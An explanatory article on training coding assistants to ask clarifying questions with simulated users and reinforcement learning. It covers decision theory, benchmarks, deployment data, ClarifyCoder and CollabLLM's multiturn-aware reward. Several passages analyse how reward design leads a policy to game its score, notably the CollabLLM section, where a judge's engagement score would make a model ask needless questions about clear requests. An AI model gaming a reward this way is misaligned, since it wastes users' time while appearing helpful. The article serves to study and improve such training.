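# Training code assistants to ask clarifying questions with simulated-user reinforcement learning

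## Why coding assistants guess, and what training them to ask involves

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write or change software on request. Some assistants answer with a single piece of code. Others, known as coding agents, open files, run commands and test their own work over dozens of steps before they return a result. Both kinds start from a request in ordinary language, which may be underspecified, meaning that it omits, states vaguely or contradicts information the assistant needs to produce the program the user wants. The assistant can then guess, or it can ask the user a clarifying question before it starts or partway through.

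Most coding assistants guess what an unclear request means instead of asking. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to change this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different behaviours and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. The model practises in conversation with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person who made the request, and the reward depends on how the conversation turns out. Most of these experiments used fairly small models, with 3 to 36 billion parameters, and compared them with commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

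Incomplete requests are common. Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 sessions with the assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. According to the summary in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), they found that developers rarely specify a task at the outset and instead refine it as they go.

### The value of a question

Suppose a user gives an assistant a table of customers and writes "remove the duplicates from these records". The user may mean rows that match in every column, or rows that share an e-mail address. Under the second reading, two rows for one customer with different phone numbers must be merged, and the program needs a rule for which number to keep. A program written for one reading will fail tests written for the other if the table includes such a customer.

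If identical rows are the right reading 60% of the time and shared addresses 40%, an assistant that always picks the likelier reading succeeds 60% of the time. An assistant that asks and gets an answer writes the right program every time, but the question takes some of the user's attention and causes a delay. If a correct program is worth 1 and the attention and delay subtract c, asking yields 1 − c and guessing yields 0.6, so asking is better whenever c is below 0.4. With a 95 to 5 split, asking would be better only if c were below 0.05.

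Decision theory calls this threshold the value of information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the assistant's best action after hearing the answer, minus that of its best action now. Here that is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The definition also covers complications that the toy example ignores. One is answerability, or whether the user can answer the question. If the user knows the answer only half of the time, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its guess, the question's value drops to 0.2. It also drops to 0.2 if the assistant writes working code for only half of the requests it understands correctly. If the assistant could find the answer by opening a file, asking the user saves only the effort of opening it.

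### Why a reward for single replies favours the guess

Developers commonly score code models by running hidden tests on the code the models write. The share of tests passed is an outcome reward, meaning a score for the final result. If each reply is scored separately this way, the guess in the example earns 0.6 on average, assuming the wrong program fails every test. The reply "Do you mean identical rows, or rows with the same e-mail address?" earns 0 because it contains no code to test.

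The question's value of 0.4 appears only after the user has answered and the assistant has written the program, when scoring has already ended. Training that maximises the single-reply score will therefore shift probability from the question to the guess, however little trouble the question causes. This happens even when the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, because the guess then scores 0.05 on average and the question scores 0. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) argues that benchmarks create the same incentive, because a model with one turn to pass the tests is not penalised for guessing.

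The remedy is to let the conversation continue and score its result, as CollabLLM, an early method of this family, does. A question then earns a reward of 1 − c, where c is the penalty for taking the user's time, or 1 if the designers set no penalty. Training requires answers to many thousands of questions, so researchers use a model to simulate the user. This model has a hidden specification, which is a complete task description or reference program that the assistant cannot see.

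Pranav M R and colleagues describe how to build such a set-up, though for image generation rather than code. They start with a detailed description of an image and have a language model split it into separate details. They hide some of these and have another model rewrite the rest as a short, natural request. The assistant sees only this request and can question a simulated user, which sees all the details but is told to answer only what the assistant asks. When the assistant has finished asking questions, it writes its own full description, and the reward is the share of hidden details that a judge model finds in it. The method is much the same for programming, except that hidden tests can replace the judge. In the duplicates example, the hidden specification might be "keep one row per e-mail address, the most recent".

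### The training methods

Researchers in this area call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing the next reply. A rollout is one complete sampled conversation or one complete agent run. Four ways of adjusting the policy recur in the experiments.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations, raising the probability that it produces the assistant's exact words. To teach a model to ask questions this way, a researcher collects underspecified requests and pairs them with good questions. The model learns to imitate those questions but gets no feedback on whether a question led to a better program.

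Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply in each pair marked as better. A pair might consist of a useful question and a premature guess. The most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. This comparison keeps the trained model from drifting too far from the original. The better reply can be chosen by a person, or by simulating what happens after each reply and comparing the results.

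Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The policy generates new rollouts, and each receives a reward. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the conversation. Training makes replies more likely if they lead to more reward than the critic estimated and less likely if they lead to less. PPO also limits how far any one update can move the policy.

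Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and instead samples several rollouts of the same task, comparing each with the group's average. For example, six of eight rollouts of the duplicates task might guess that the user means identical rows, while the other two ask and incur a penalty of 0.1. If the hidden specification calls for one row per e-mail address, the guesses score 0 and the asking rollouts 0.9. The average is 0.225, so the asking rollouts are 0.675 above it and the update makes asking more likely. If the specification calls for identical rows, the guesses score 1 and the average is 0.975, so the asking rollouts are 0.075 below it. Over many tasks with the 60–40 split, the large gains outweigh the small losses, and the policy learns to ask.

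The standard form of GRPO, however, also divides each difference by the spread of scores within the group. In this example, the division makes the gain and the loss equally large, at about 1.7. Because the identical-rows tasks are more frequent, the updates would on balance discourage asking, even though asking scores higher on average. In real groups the guesses vary, which softens the effect, and some versions of GRPO omit the division. Another problem arises when all eight rollouts guess. The group then contains no question to compare with the guesses, so the policy cannot learn that asking would have scored higher. This is a reason to begin with supervised examples, or with a prompt that encourages questions.

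PPO and GRPO share another problem when the only reward comes at the end. If the assistant asked three questions and only one improved the result, the final score is not enough to identify which one. Working that out is called credit assignment.

### What guessing costs

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measured how much there is to gain from asking on real software projects. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) from twelve Python repositories, with tests that check whether a fix works. Human annotators had already confirmed that these issues contain enough information to solve them. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then summarized each issue, with instructions to make the summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve the problem from it.

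Six models attempted the issues under three conditions. In the Full condition, the agent read the original issue and could not contact the user. In the Hidden condition, it read only the summary and again could not contact the user. In the Interaction condition, it read the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, that had the original issue and a list of the files that needed changing. If this material didn't answer a question, the simulated user replied that it did not have the information.

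Every model solved significantly more issues in the Interaction condition than in the Hidden condition, and significantly more again in the Full condition. The largest relative improvement from interaction was 74%, roughly equivalent to going from 20% of issues solved to 35%. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, reached 89% of its success rate in the Full condition. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, both from 2024, reached up to 80%. The open models DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, also from 2024, reached 59% and 54%.

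These gains show how much the information helps an agent that asks for it. They are little evidence of whether an agent would ask on its own, because the prompt in this experiment required it to ask and stated that the user was holding back useful details. The summaries also left out more detail than most real requests do. The median summary kept only 3% of the named entities in the original issue, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally underspecified issues had more code snippets, error messages and file references than the summaries did.

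In a separate experiment, asking was optional. The agent received either the full issue or the summary, at random, along with one of three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows the share of issues on which each model asked something within its first three turns, calculated from the error rates that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report. An ideal model would score 100% on summaries and 0% on full issues.

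| Model | Neutral prompt: summaries | Neutral prompt: full issues | Strong encouragement: summaries | Strong encouragement: full issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |

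Only the two Sonnet models came close to telling underspecified issues from complete ones, and Sonnet 3.5 did best with the middle prompt, which the table omits. Llama asked questions about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. Stronger encouragement made DeepSeek-V2 ask less. Qwen 3 Coder, which rivals Sonnet 4 at solving fully described issues, never asked, and a model like that would give GRPO no questions to reinforce. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that prompting is too unreliable and that the skill needs dedicated training. Their conclusion is based on models from 2024 and 2025, and there are other approaches. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a training-free method that runs code to find out which open choices would change the program's behaviour before asking the user about them, and reports better selection of questions with four coding agents.

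The models also asked different kinds of questions. The Sonnet models usually looked through the code first, then asked an average of about four questions, mostly about the behaviour the user expected. Qwen 3 Coder, when the prompt forced it to ask, asked roughly six questions and obtained only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for implementation details that the person reporting a bug would not know. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a model clarifies, and rewarding a model simply for asking could easily produce one that behaves like Llama.

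### Why the gap can look enormous

ClarEval reports that GPT-4o solved 89.02% of its tasks after clarification and 8.94% without it. The tasks in this comparison come from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises in which the model completes one function. To make them ambiguous, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each exercise in three ways. One version omitted the goal, another removed technical constraints, and the last replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up" or "organize". GPT-4o did worst with vague terms, solving 6.71% of tasks, compared with 9.76% when the goal was missing and 10.37% when constraints were missing. These percentages match 146 of HumanEval's 164 exercises solved with clarification and between 11 and 17 without it.

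The 80-point gap between the ambiguous and clarified conditions is the most that perfect questions with perfect answers could recover. GPT-4o asked no questions in either condition. In the ambiguous condition it had to write code straight away, and in the clarified condition an oracle gave it the missing information from the answer key.

Several features of the design widen the gap. Reviewers kept a rewritten exercise only if a programmer could not solve it without making assumptions, so a low score in the ambiguous condition was almost a requirement for inclusion. A HumanEval exercise has no surrounding code to search for clues, whereas an agent in a repository can reproduce an error or read how neighbouring functions behave. The tests require exact behaviour and give no credit for a reasonable alternative. An exercise without its goal also has far more than two readings, and even the most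 likely one may have only a small chance of being right. Yet the exercises are easy enough that GPT-4o solves nearly all of them once it knows the goal. Li and colleagues did correct one artefact by repairing function names that failed to match the tests. They also had two experts rate the naturalness of 50 rewritten requests beside real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the ratings were close (4.12 against 4.25 out of 5). This suggests that the requests sound like something a person would type, but it is less clear whether people type them with so little context.

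More capable models still have this problem. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and published results for current models in October 2026. Without access to the client, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed all tests on 6% of tasks. This rose to 49% after it questioned a simulated client, and to 75% when it was given the complete requirements. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, were 5%, 39% and 71%. Some of the initial failure was unavoidable, because the hidden requirements include the interfaces through which the tests call the program, and a model can't guess those. The instructions also told the agents to ask questions. Still, Luna missed about 38% of the gain that was possible with complete requirements, and GLM missed about 48%.

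Some of that loss occurs after the client has answered. When Li and colleagues later quizzed the agents about requirements the client had fully disclosed, the nine models in the study got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong. The assumption that asking always succeeds is therefore somewhat optimistic, even with a cooperative client.

### How often deployed agents ask

AI labs publish little about how often their coding assistants ask for clarification. The main exception is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The software vendor Cosmic, in a blog post about the study, reports that Claude Code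 asked a question in 16.4% of turns on these tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for these stops. In 35% of cases the agent was offering a choice between approaches, and in 13% it was clarifying a vague or incomplete request. Other stops involved test results, missing passwords or permission to proceed. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan for approval before acting, may affect the count.

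Independent data show a much lower rate of questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who agreed to log their work. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Anthropic had found more questions than interruptions, and Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising given Anthropic's figures. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something did not work after about 46% of turns. The developers in the study are early adopters on public projects, a narrower group than Claude Code's customers, and the two teams may also have counted different events as questions.

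The training experiments define ask rate as the share of tasks on which the assistant asks at least one question, and neither figure measures that. A task can run to many turns, most of which call for no question, so an assistant that asks on 3% of turns could be asking on a considerably higher share of tasks. Some of the pushback also concerns plain bugs rather than problems the agent should have asked about.

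Anthropic reports in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude in ambiguous scenarios and reinforces the choice to pause over the choice to assume. It describes the difficulty as one of balance, because an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Anthropic cites the doubling of Claude's questions on complex tasks as a sign of the training's effect. But without a comparison model that was not trained on those scenarios, it is hard to know how much of the doubling comes from the training rather than from the tasks or Plan Mode.

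## Supervised training on deliberately damaged problem statements (ClarifyCoder)

The simplest way to train an assistant to ask clarifying questions is to show it examples, with no simulated user and no reward. A researcher takes complete programming problems, damages some on purpose, and fine-tunes a model to answer the damaged ones with questions and the intact ones with code. *ClarifyCoder* (2025) did this with DeepSeek Coder 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model became better at asking, but on unclear problems it wrote fewer correct programs than before.

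Before ClarifyCoder, *Python Code Generation by Asking Clarification Questions* (Li, Mesgar and colleagues, 2023) introduced CodeClarQA, a dataset that adds synthetic clarifying questions and answers to existing program descriptions and code. ClarifyCoder goes further by trying to train the model to decide for itself whether to ask a question or write code.

### The HumanEvalComm benchmark

The main test of ClarifyCoder is HumanEvalComm, a benchmark made from the short Python exercises of HumanEval. Its designers damaged the exercise descriptions by making them ambiguous (open to more than one reading), inconsistent (self-contradictory), or incomplete (missing something the programmer needs). These three kinds of damage can occur alone or in any combination, which gives seven types. Not every exercise has a version of every type, and only about a dozen have a version with all three kinds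 of damage.

The first exercise in HumanEval asks for a function, `has_close_elements`, that takes a list of numbers and a threshold and checks whether any two of the numbers are closer than the threshold. For the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the correct result is False because the nearest numbers are 1.0 apart. The table uses illustrative wording to show how each kind of damage could affect this exercise.

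| Damage | What the model reads | A question that would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Check whether any two numbers in the list are closer to each other than the threshold. | None needed |
| Ambiguity | Check whether the list has numbers close together, given the threshold. | Do you mean any two numbers, or only numbers next to each other in the list? |
| Inconsistency | The original description, with an example in which 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5 give True. | The example contradicts the description. Which one is right? |
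| Incompleteness | Take a list of numbers and a threshold, and return True or False. | What must be true of the list for the function to return True? |

The two readings of the ambiguous version lead to different programs. With the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a threshold of 0.3, a program that compares all pairs returns True, while one that compares only neighbours returns False. If the description also had the contradictory example, the model would need to ask about both problems. HumanEvalComm also changes the function's name from `has_close_elements`, which reveals most of the task, to `candidate`.

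A model given a damaged description can reply with code or with questions. If it asks questions, a second language model answers them from the original description, which serves as the hidden specification, and the first model then writes its program. HumanEvalComm scores this exchange in several ways. The communication rate measures how often a model asks instead of writing code, and corresponds to the ask rate on damaged problems. A judge model assesses whether the questions are useful, which gives the good question rate. Pass@1 is the share of problems on which the model's first program passes all the tests.

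Because every description in HumanEvalComm is damaged, a model that always asks gets a perfect communication rate. The good question rate guards against empty questions such as "Could you clarify?", but neither score measures whether a model also questions undamaged descriptions. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B questioned complete issues about as often as underspecified ones, and a model like that could still score well on HumanEvalComm.

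### How ClarifyCoder trains the model

*ClarifyCoder* starts from existing programming datasets that pair problems with working solutions. It first prompts a language model to damage some of the problem descriptions. This is much cheaper than collecting unclear requests from users, and the change made to each clear problem shows what a good question should ask about.

The second step is to write clarifying questions for the damaged descriptions. These questions replace the solutions as the target replies. A training example for the ambiguous exercise in the table would therefore consist of the vague description and the question about neighbouring numbers, with no answer from a user and no finished program.

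The third step mixes these examples with ordinary ones, in which the description is clear and the target is code. If every example ended in a question, the model could reduce its training error by always asking. The ordinary examples train it to distinguish the two kinds of problem and help it retain its programming ability. Supervised fine-tuning on the mixture then makes the model more likely to ask a question when the description is damaged and to write code when it is clear.

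### More questions, fewer correct programs

On clear HumanEval problems, the model's Pass@1 stayed between 73% and 75%, so learning to ask did little or no harm to its ordinary programming. *ClarifyCoder* does not separately report how often the model asked unnecessary questions. However, HumanEval normally allows only one reply, and a question would fail the tests. If the evaluation followed this practice, the Pass@1 scores imply that the model asked questions about at most roughly a quarter of the clear problems.

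On damaged problems, however, fine-tuning made DeepSeek Coder less accurate. The original model reached a Pass@1 of 41.95% after any clarification, while two fine-tuned versions reached 35.3% and 29.38%, relative losses of 16% and 30%. The original model's score on clear problems suggests that perfect clarification could have raised its Pass@1 on damaged ones by about 30 percentage points.

Something more likely went wrong during the conversation than in the model's general programming skill, because the score on clear problems held up. The training examples with questions stop before the user replies, so they give the model no practice in turning an answer into a program. The damaged description is also still in the conversation when the answer arrives, and the model has learned to respond to such descriptions with questions, so it may ask again when it should write code. The model may also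 have asked some questions where it would otherwise have guessed correctly. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a model that has seen its exercises may recognise one from a damaged description. The pass rates alone can't separate these explanations.

*ClarifyCoder* concludes that its method improves communication while maintaining the ability to generate code. That is accurate for clear problems. But when a request is unclear, the purpose of asking a question is to get a better program, and the original model produced better programs for such requests.

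### A separate detector for unclear requests

ClarifyCoder uses one model to decide whether to ask a question, write the question and write the program. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) divides these jobs among three models. A small classifier based on the language model DistilBERT rates how clear a request is on a four-point scale. If the request is unclear, a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about 1 billion parameters, writes clarifying questions. After the user replies, the classifier rates the whole exchange again, and the cycle repeats until the request is clear enough or the system reaches a limit. An ordinary copy of Gemma then writes the answer.

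GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, produced the training data for both parts. It generated 4,161 usable requests with clarity ratings for the classifier, and 9,969 pairs of requests and clarifying questions for the question writer. Some of these requests contained only code and didn't say what the user wanted done with it. Others described a problem, such as a database connection that kept producing errors, without showing any code.

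The classifier was right 73% of the time. Some of its errors may be harmless, since confusing two neighbouring levels of clarity need not change the decision to ask. Darji and Lutellier also argue that an unnecessary question does little harm. That depends on the user's patience. In their set-up, the question writer took an average of 133 seconds per request, though faster hardware would shorten the wait.

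Ten computing students with two to four years of coding experience compared the fine-tuned model's questions with the original Gemma's on 100 requests. They preferred the fine-tuned model's questions 68% of the time for precision and focus, but only 45% of the time for how well the questions fitted the programming task. Most of the remaining ratings of fit were ties. Darji and Lutellier measured a medium effect for precision and small effects for the other criteria, although they describe all the effects as large in their summary.

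In a second study, which compared complete conversations, the students preferred the new system much more strongly. They rated its final answer as more correct in 66% of 50 cases and never as less correct. But the new system received extra information from a simulated user, while the original Gemma had to answer the vague request directly. The study did not test the original Gemma asking its own questions and receiving answers. The result therefore mostly reflects the value of the extra information, and it is hard to say how much the fine-tuning contributed. The students also judged the answers by reading them, which is weaker evidence than running the code against tests.

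An example conversation in *Curiosity by Design* shows why this matters. A user submits an unfinished JavaScript function with a note to fetch user data from an API, a service that other programs can call. The system asks which data the function should return and what should happen if the call fails. The user answers only the first question, and the system writes a function that returns a name, an e-mail address and an identifier. Both questions were sensible, but the system never asked for the API's web address, which no assistant could have guessed. The function therefore calls a placeholder address and cannot work until the user supplies the real one.

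### What a model can learn by imitation

Many code models seldom treat a question as an acceptable reply to a programming request. Imitation can teach them that it is acceptable, what a specific question looks like, and which features of a text often signal trouble, such as an undefined term or an example that conflicts with the description. This makes supervised training a natural first stage before reinforcement learning. CLARITI, a later project that rewards the questions themselves, also includes a result from supervised training alone.

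Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate target replies but not how valuable a question is, because its loss has no term for the user's time or the quality of the final program. The loss is the sum of −log π(y | x) over the training examples, where x is the request, y is the target reply and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that reply.

Suppose the training data include 100 requests that the model cannot tell apart from "remove the duplicates from these records". The target response is a question for 40 of them and code for the other 60. If p is the model's probability of asking, the part of the training loss that depends on this choice is −40 log p − 60 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.4. The model therefore learns to ask 40% of the time, regardless of how much a question inconveniences the user.

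As before, assume that a guess is right 60% of the time and that asking always leads to the right program. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking yields 0.9, so the model should always ask. The imitating model asks only 40% of the time and averages 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the user is busy and the penalty is 0.5, the model should never ask, because guessing yields 0.6 and asking yields 0.5. The imitating model still asks 40% of the time and averages 0.56.

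Changing the mixture to 80 damaged examples and the same 60 clear ones raises the learned probability to 57%, although nothing about the users or their requests has changed. A researcher can adjust the mixture until the model asks at a reasonable overall rate, but this alone cannot teach the model to save its questions for cases where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

A related problem is that the labels show whether a description is damaged but not whether the damage matters. In the inconsistent version of the exercise above, a programmer might reasonably treat the example as a typo and follow the description, but the training target would still be a question. Other damage may be impossible to see. For example, deleting the requirement that a customer database keep the most recent of two duplicate records may leave a description that reads perfectly well. A target question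 about which record to keep then depends on knowledge of the original text. The model can't learn to detect the deletion, but it may learn to ask about such details in general, even when any choice would do.

The training also doesn't check whether the target questions are any good. For the ambiguous exercise, a data generator might write "Should the threshold be a whole number or a decimal?" instead of asking about neighbouring numbers. That question is useless because the function's first line already specifies a decimal. But fine-tuning would teach it as readily as a useful question, since no one answers the question during training and no program is written using the answer.

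### Damaged problems and real requests

Synthetic damage starts from a complete description, which a real user may never have had. In the duplicates example, a researcher who deletes the rule for conflicting phone numbers can restore it, so a question about it has an answer. A real customer may not have noticed that the records conflict, and may need to see some of them before deciding. Training on damaged problems gives the model no experience of replies such as "I don't know" or "What do you suggest?"

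A damaged exercise also lacks the surrounding files and error messages that might supply the missing detail in a real project. A model trained only on such exercises has no chance to learn to look for an answer before asking the user.

Deliberately damaging a problem statement can leave traces that natural omissions lack, such as one vague phrase in an otherwise exact description or a false example beneath a correct explanation. A model can learn to spot these traces without learning much about what a programmer needs to know. HumanEvalComm can't easily expose this weakness because its descriptions, like ClarifyCoder's training problems, are edited versions of complete ones. The students' ratings of *Curiosity by Design* have a similar limitation, since GPT-4o-mini generated the test requests with the same prompt template as the training data, although Darji and Lutellier then checked them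 by hand.

Real conversations are an alternative source of training data, but they are difficult to use. Darji and Lutellier first collected unclear requests, clarifying questions and answers from the issue threads of the top 1,000 GitHub projects. This data was so noisy that training on it made their model worse, and they switched to synthetic data.

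## Rewarding a reply by the simulated conversation that follows (CollabLLM)

ClarifyCoder's model learned to imitate questions but never received answers to them, so nothing in its training showed which questions lead to better programs. CollabLLM, a method from Stanford University, Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology, gets that information by simulating several ways the conversation could continue after each reply. It scores these continuations and uses the average as the reply's reward. Two methods from 2024 had already looked ahead in more limited ways.

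### Looking one answer ahead

Chat models learn much of their behaviour from people who compare two replies and mark the better one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this practice discourages questions, just as scoring single replies with tests does, because the annotators see only the conversation so far. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, they proposed judging a question only after the user has answered it and the model has replied again.

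The experiments tested the idea on short factual queries from real Google searches rather than on code. Many queries had several recorded answers because annotators had understood them differently. Each recorded answer stands for one simulated user. When the model asks a clarifying question, a second language model answers it on behalf of each user, and each user then gets a final answer. The question's score is the share of users who receive the answer they expected. A direct answer is the same for everyone, so its score is the share of users who expected that answer.

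For a query with three different expected answers, a direct answer can score at most 1/3, while a question that separates all three readings can score 1. A question that helps only one user also scores 1/3, and Zhang and colleagues break this tie in favour of the direct answer to discourage pointless questions. They then train with DPO on the resulting pairs of better and worse replies.

They measured success with F1, which scores the overlap between the model's answers and the expected ones from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B scored 31.5 after supervised training to ask a question every time. DPO with an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, lowered the score to 30.9. DPO with the simulated answers instead raised it to 36.5. On two other models, each with 7 billion parameters, DPO with the simulated answers also scored more than 4 points higher than DPO with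 the single-reply reward model.

Some of this gain may come from hints, because the simulated user knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it. For Llama 3, F1 also rose from 37.6 to 42.9 on unambiguous queries, which have only one expected answer and so nothing to disambiguate. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but hints could also explain it. The same risk exists in programming whenever the simulated user can see the hidden specification.

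When the model could choose between asking and answering, the benefit was smaller. Llama 3's F1 rose from 28.2 with supervised training to 29.1 with DPO. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices that asked equally often. It was somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be good enough (61.9% against 55.4%).

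### Practising with the answer

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) runs the simulation until the model gives a final answer, however many questions it asks first. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from recorded conversations in which each assistant turn is labeled "clarify" or "answer". Each turn yields a pair for DPO, with the recorded reply as the better one and a reply of the opposite kind, written by a larger model, as the worse one.

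During training, the policy writes its own reply to each turn, and this reply replaces one example in the pair. If the policy answers when the label calls for a question, or the reverse, its reply becomes the new worse example. If it chooses correctly, the conversation continues with a simulated user until the policy gives its final answer. The whole exchange then becomes the new better example if that answer is right, and the new worse example if it is wrong, even if the policy asked a sensible question first.

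One of the three test tasks, AmbigSQL, involved code. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite clear requests for database queries to make them ambiguous about which information the user wants, which records to cover, or how to present the results. For example, "Show details about singers" leaves open which details the user wants. The policy had to produce an SQL query that returned the same result as the reference query.

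With only 50 training conversations, Zephyr 7B, an open model, chose correctly between asking and answering 77.4% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 80.8% after ACT. The gap was much larger for the resulting queries, which gave the right result in 21.9% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 43.6% after ACT. In conversations where the model had asked a question, the figures were 13.9% and 38.1%. The supervised model had learned to ask but often could not use the answer, and ClarifyCoder may have had the same problem.

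Another experiment by Chen and colleagues, on questions about financial tables, supports the same conclusion. Removing the simulated conversations from ACT hardly affected the model's choice between asking and answering, but the model's F1 after a clarifying question fell from 57.2 to 50.1.

ACT's advantage on AmbigSQL nearly disappeared with more data. With 250 training conversations, the ACT model produced the right result in 52.3% of cases, compared with 51.0% for supervised fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, reached 63.5% with ten example conversations in its prompt.

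ACT also depends on the labels to decide when a question is appropriate. Chen and colleagues say that assuming these labels are objective is part of their work's biggest limitation. Deciding whether to ask also looks too easy on AmbigSQL, because supervised fine-tuning on 250 conversations was enough for a model to get it right 99.8% of the time. The language model that made the requests ambiguous may have left recognisable traces. Deliberately damaged problem statements have the same weakness.

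### The multiturn-aware reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do without such labels. Their reward doesn't depend on whether a reply is a question, a program or a mixture of both, only on how the conversation turns out. They call it the multiturn-aware reward (MR). In slightly simplified notation:

MR(m) = average of R(h + m + f) over possible futures f

R(t) = S(t) − min(λ × tokens(t), 1) + J(t)

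Here m is the reply to score, h is the conversation before it, and f is a possible continuation. Together they form a conversation t, whose score is R(t).

The first term, S(t), is the task score. For programming, it reflects whether the last program in the conversation passes the hidden tests, so a question in the first reply can earn credit for a program that appears two replies later.

The second term penalizes length, as a proxy for the user's effort in reading and writing. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For programming, Wu and colleagues set the penalty per token, λ, to 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens subtract 0.5 from the reward. The penalty is capped at 1, which a conversation reaches at 2,000 tokens.

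The third term, J(t), is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model, which judges how engaging and interactive the assistant is. The published rubric has three levels, the lowest for an assistant that asks few questions and the highest for one that asks all relevant questions and clearly addresses the user's needs.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user in these future conversations. They gave it the full task description and the conversation so far, and told it to act like a busy person who is vague at first, makes occasional mistakes and avoids small talk. In one sample conversation, the user asks for a function that replaces values in a table and only later mentions which error it should raise if the input is not a table. This user also volunteers information and corrects mistakes, so an assistant that guesses wrongly may still recover.

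Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so a window, w, limits the number of further turns, each consisting of a user message and an assistant reply. With w = 0, the reply is scored immediately, and a question earns no task reward. With w = 1, the user can answer the question and the assistant can then write a program. With w = 2, there is also time for a second question or a correction. Wu and colleagues trained with w = 2 and averaged the scores of three simulated futures. Scoring a single reply can therefore require six user messages and six further assistant replies, plus the judge's assessments.

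### A guess and a question compared

This table shows how the terms combine for the request to remove duplicate customer records. Its numbers are invented, except λ, which is 0.0005 as in the paper.

| | Wrong guess | Right guess | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task score | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average length | 1,200 tokens | 400 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Length penalty | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
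| Judge's score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Multiturn-aware reward | 0.03 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

After the wrong guess, the simulated user notices the error in one of the three futures, and the assistant repairs the program. In the other two, the program still fails at the end of the window. The right guess completes the task immediately. Asking the question always leads to the right program but makes the conversation longer.

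Without the judge's score, the rewards would be −0.27 for the wrong guess, 0.80 for the right one and 0.60 for the question. Asking would then earn a higher reward on average whenever the guess has less than about an 81% chance of being right. The policy should therefore ask when the split between the two readings is 60–40 and guess when it is 95–5, which is the desired behaviour.

With the judge's score included, the question now earns 1.30, more than even a correct guess, so a policy that maximises the reward would ask about every such request, including those whose meaning is certain. Wu and Galley (2025), in a blog post on *CollabLLM*, explain that asking is not always better than answering and that the reward lets the model learn which one a task requires. The model can learn this only if the judge withholds credit for unnecessary questions.

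### The tokenising example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the reward with a request for a Python function that tokenises a text file, splitting it into words and punctuation marks. The user gives the function's name and input and wants it to use NLTK, a library for processing language. The user doesn't specify which NLTK tokeniser to use, how to handle errors or whether to clean up the text first.

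One model answered with a complete program that converted the text to lower case, removed the punctuation and deleted stop words (common words such as "the"). The simulated user had asked for none of this and later objected, but the final program still deleted the stop words and failed the tests.

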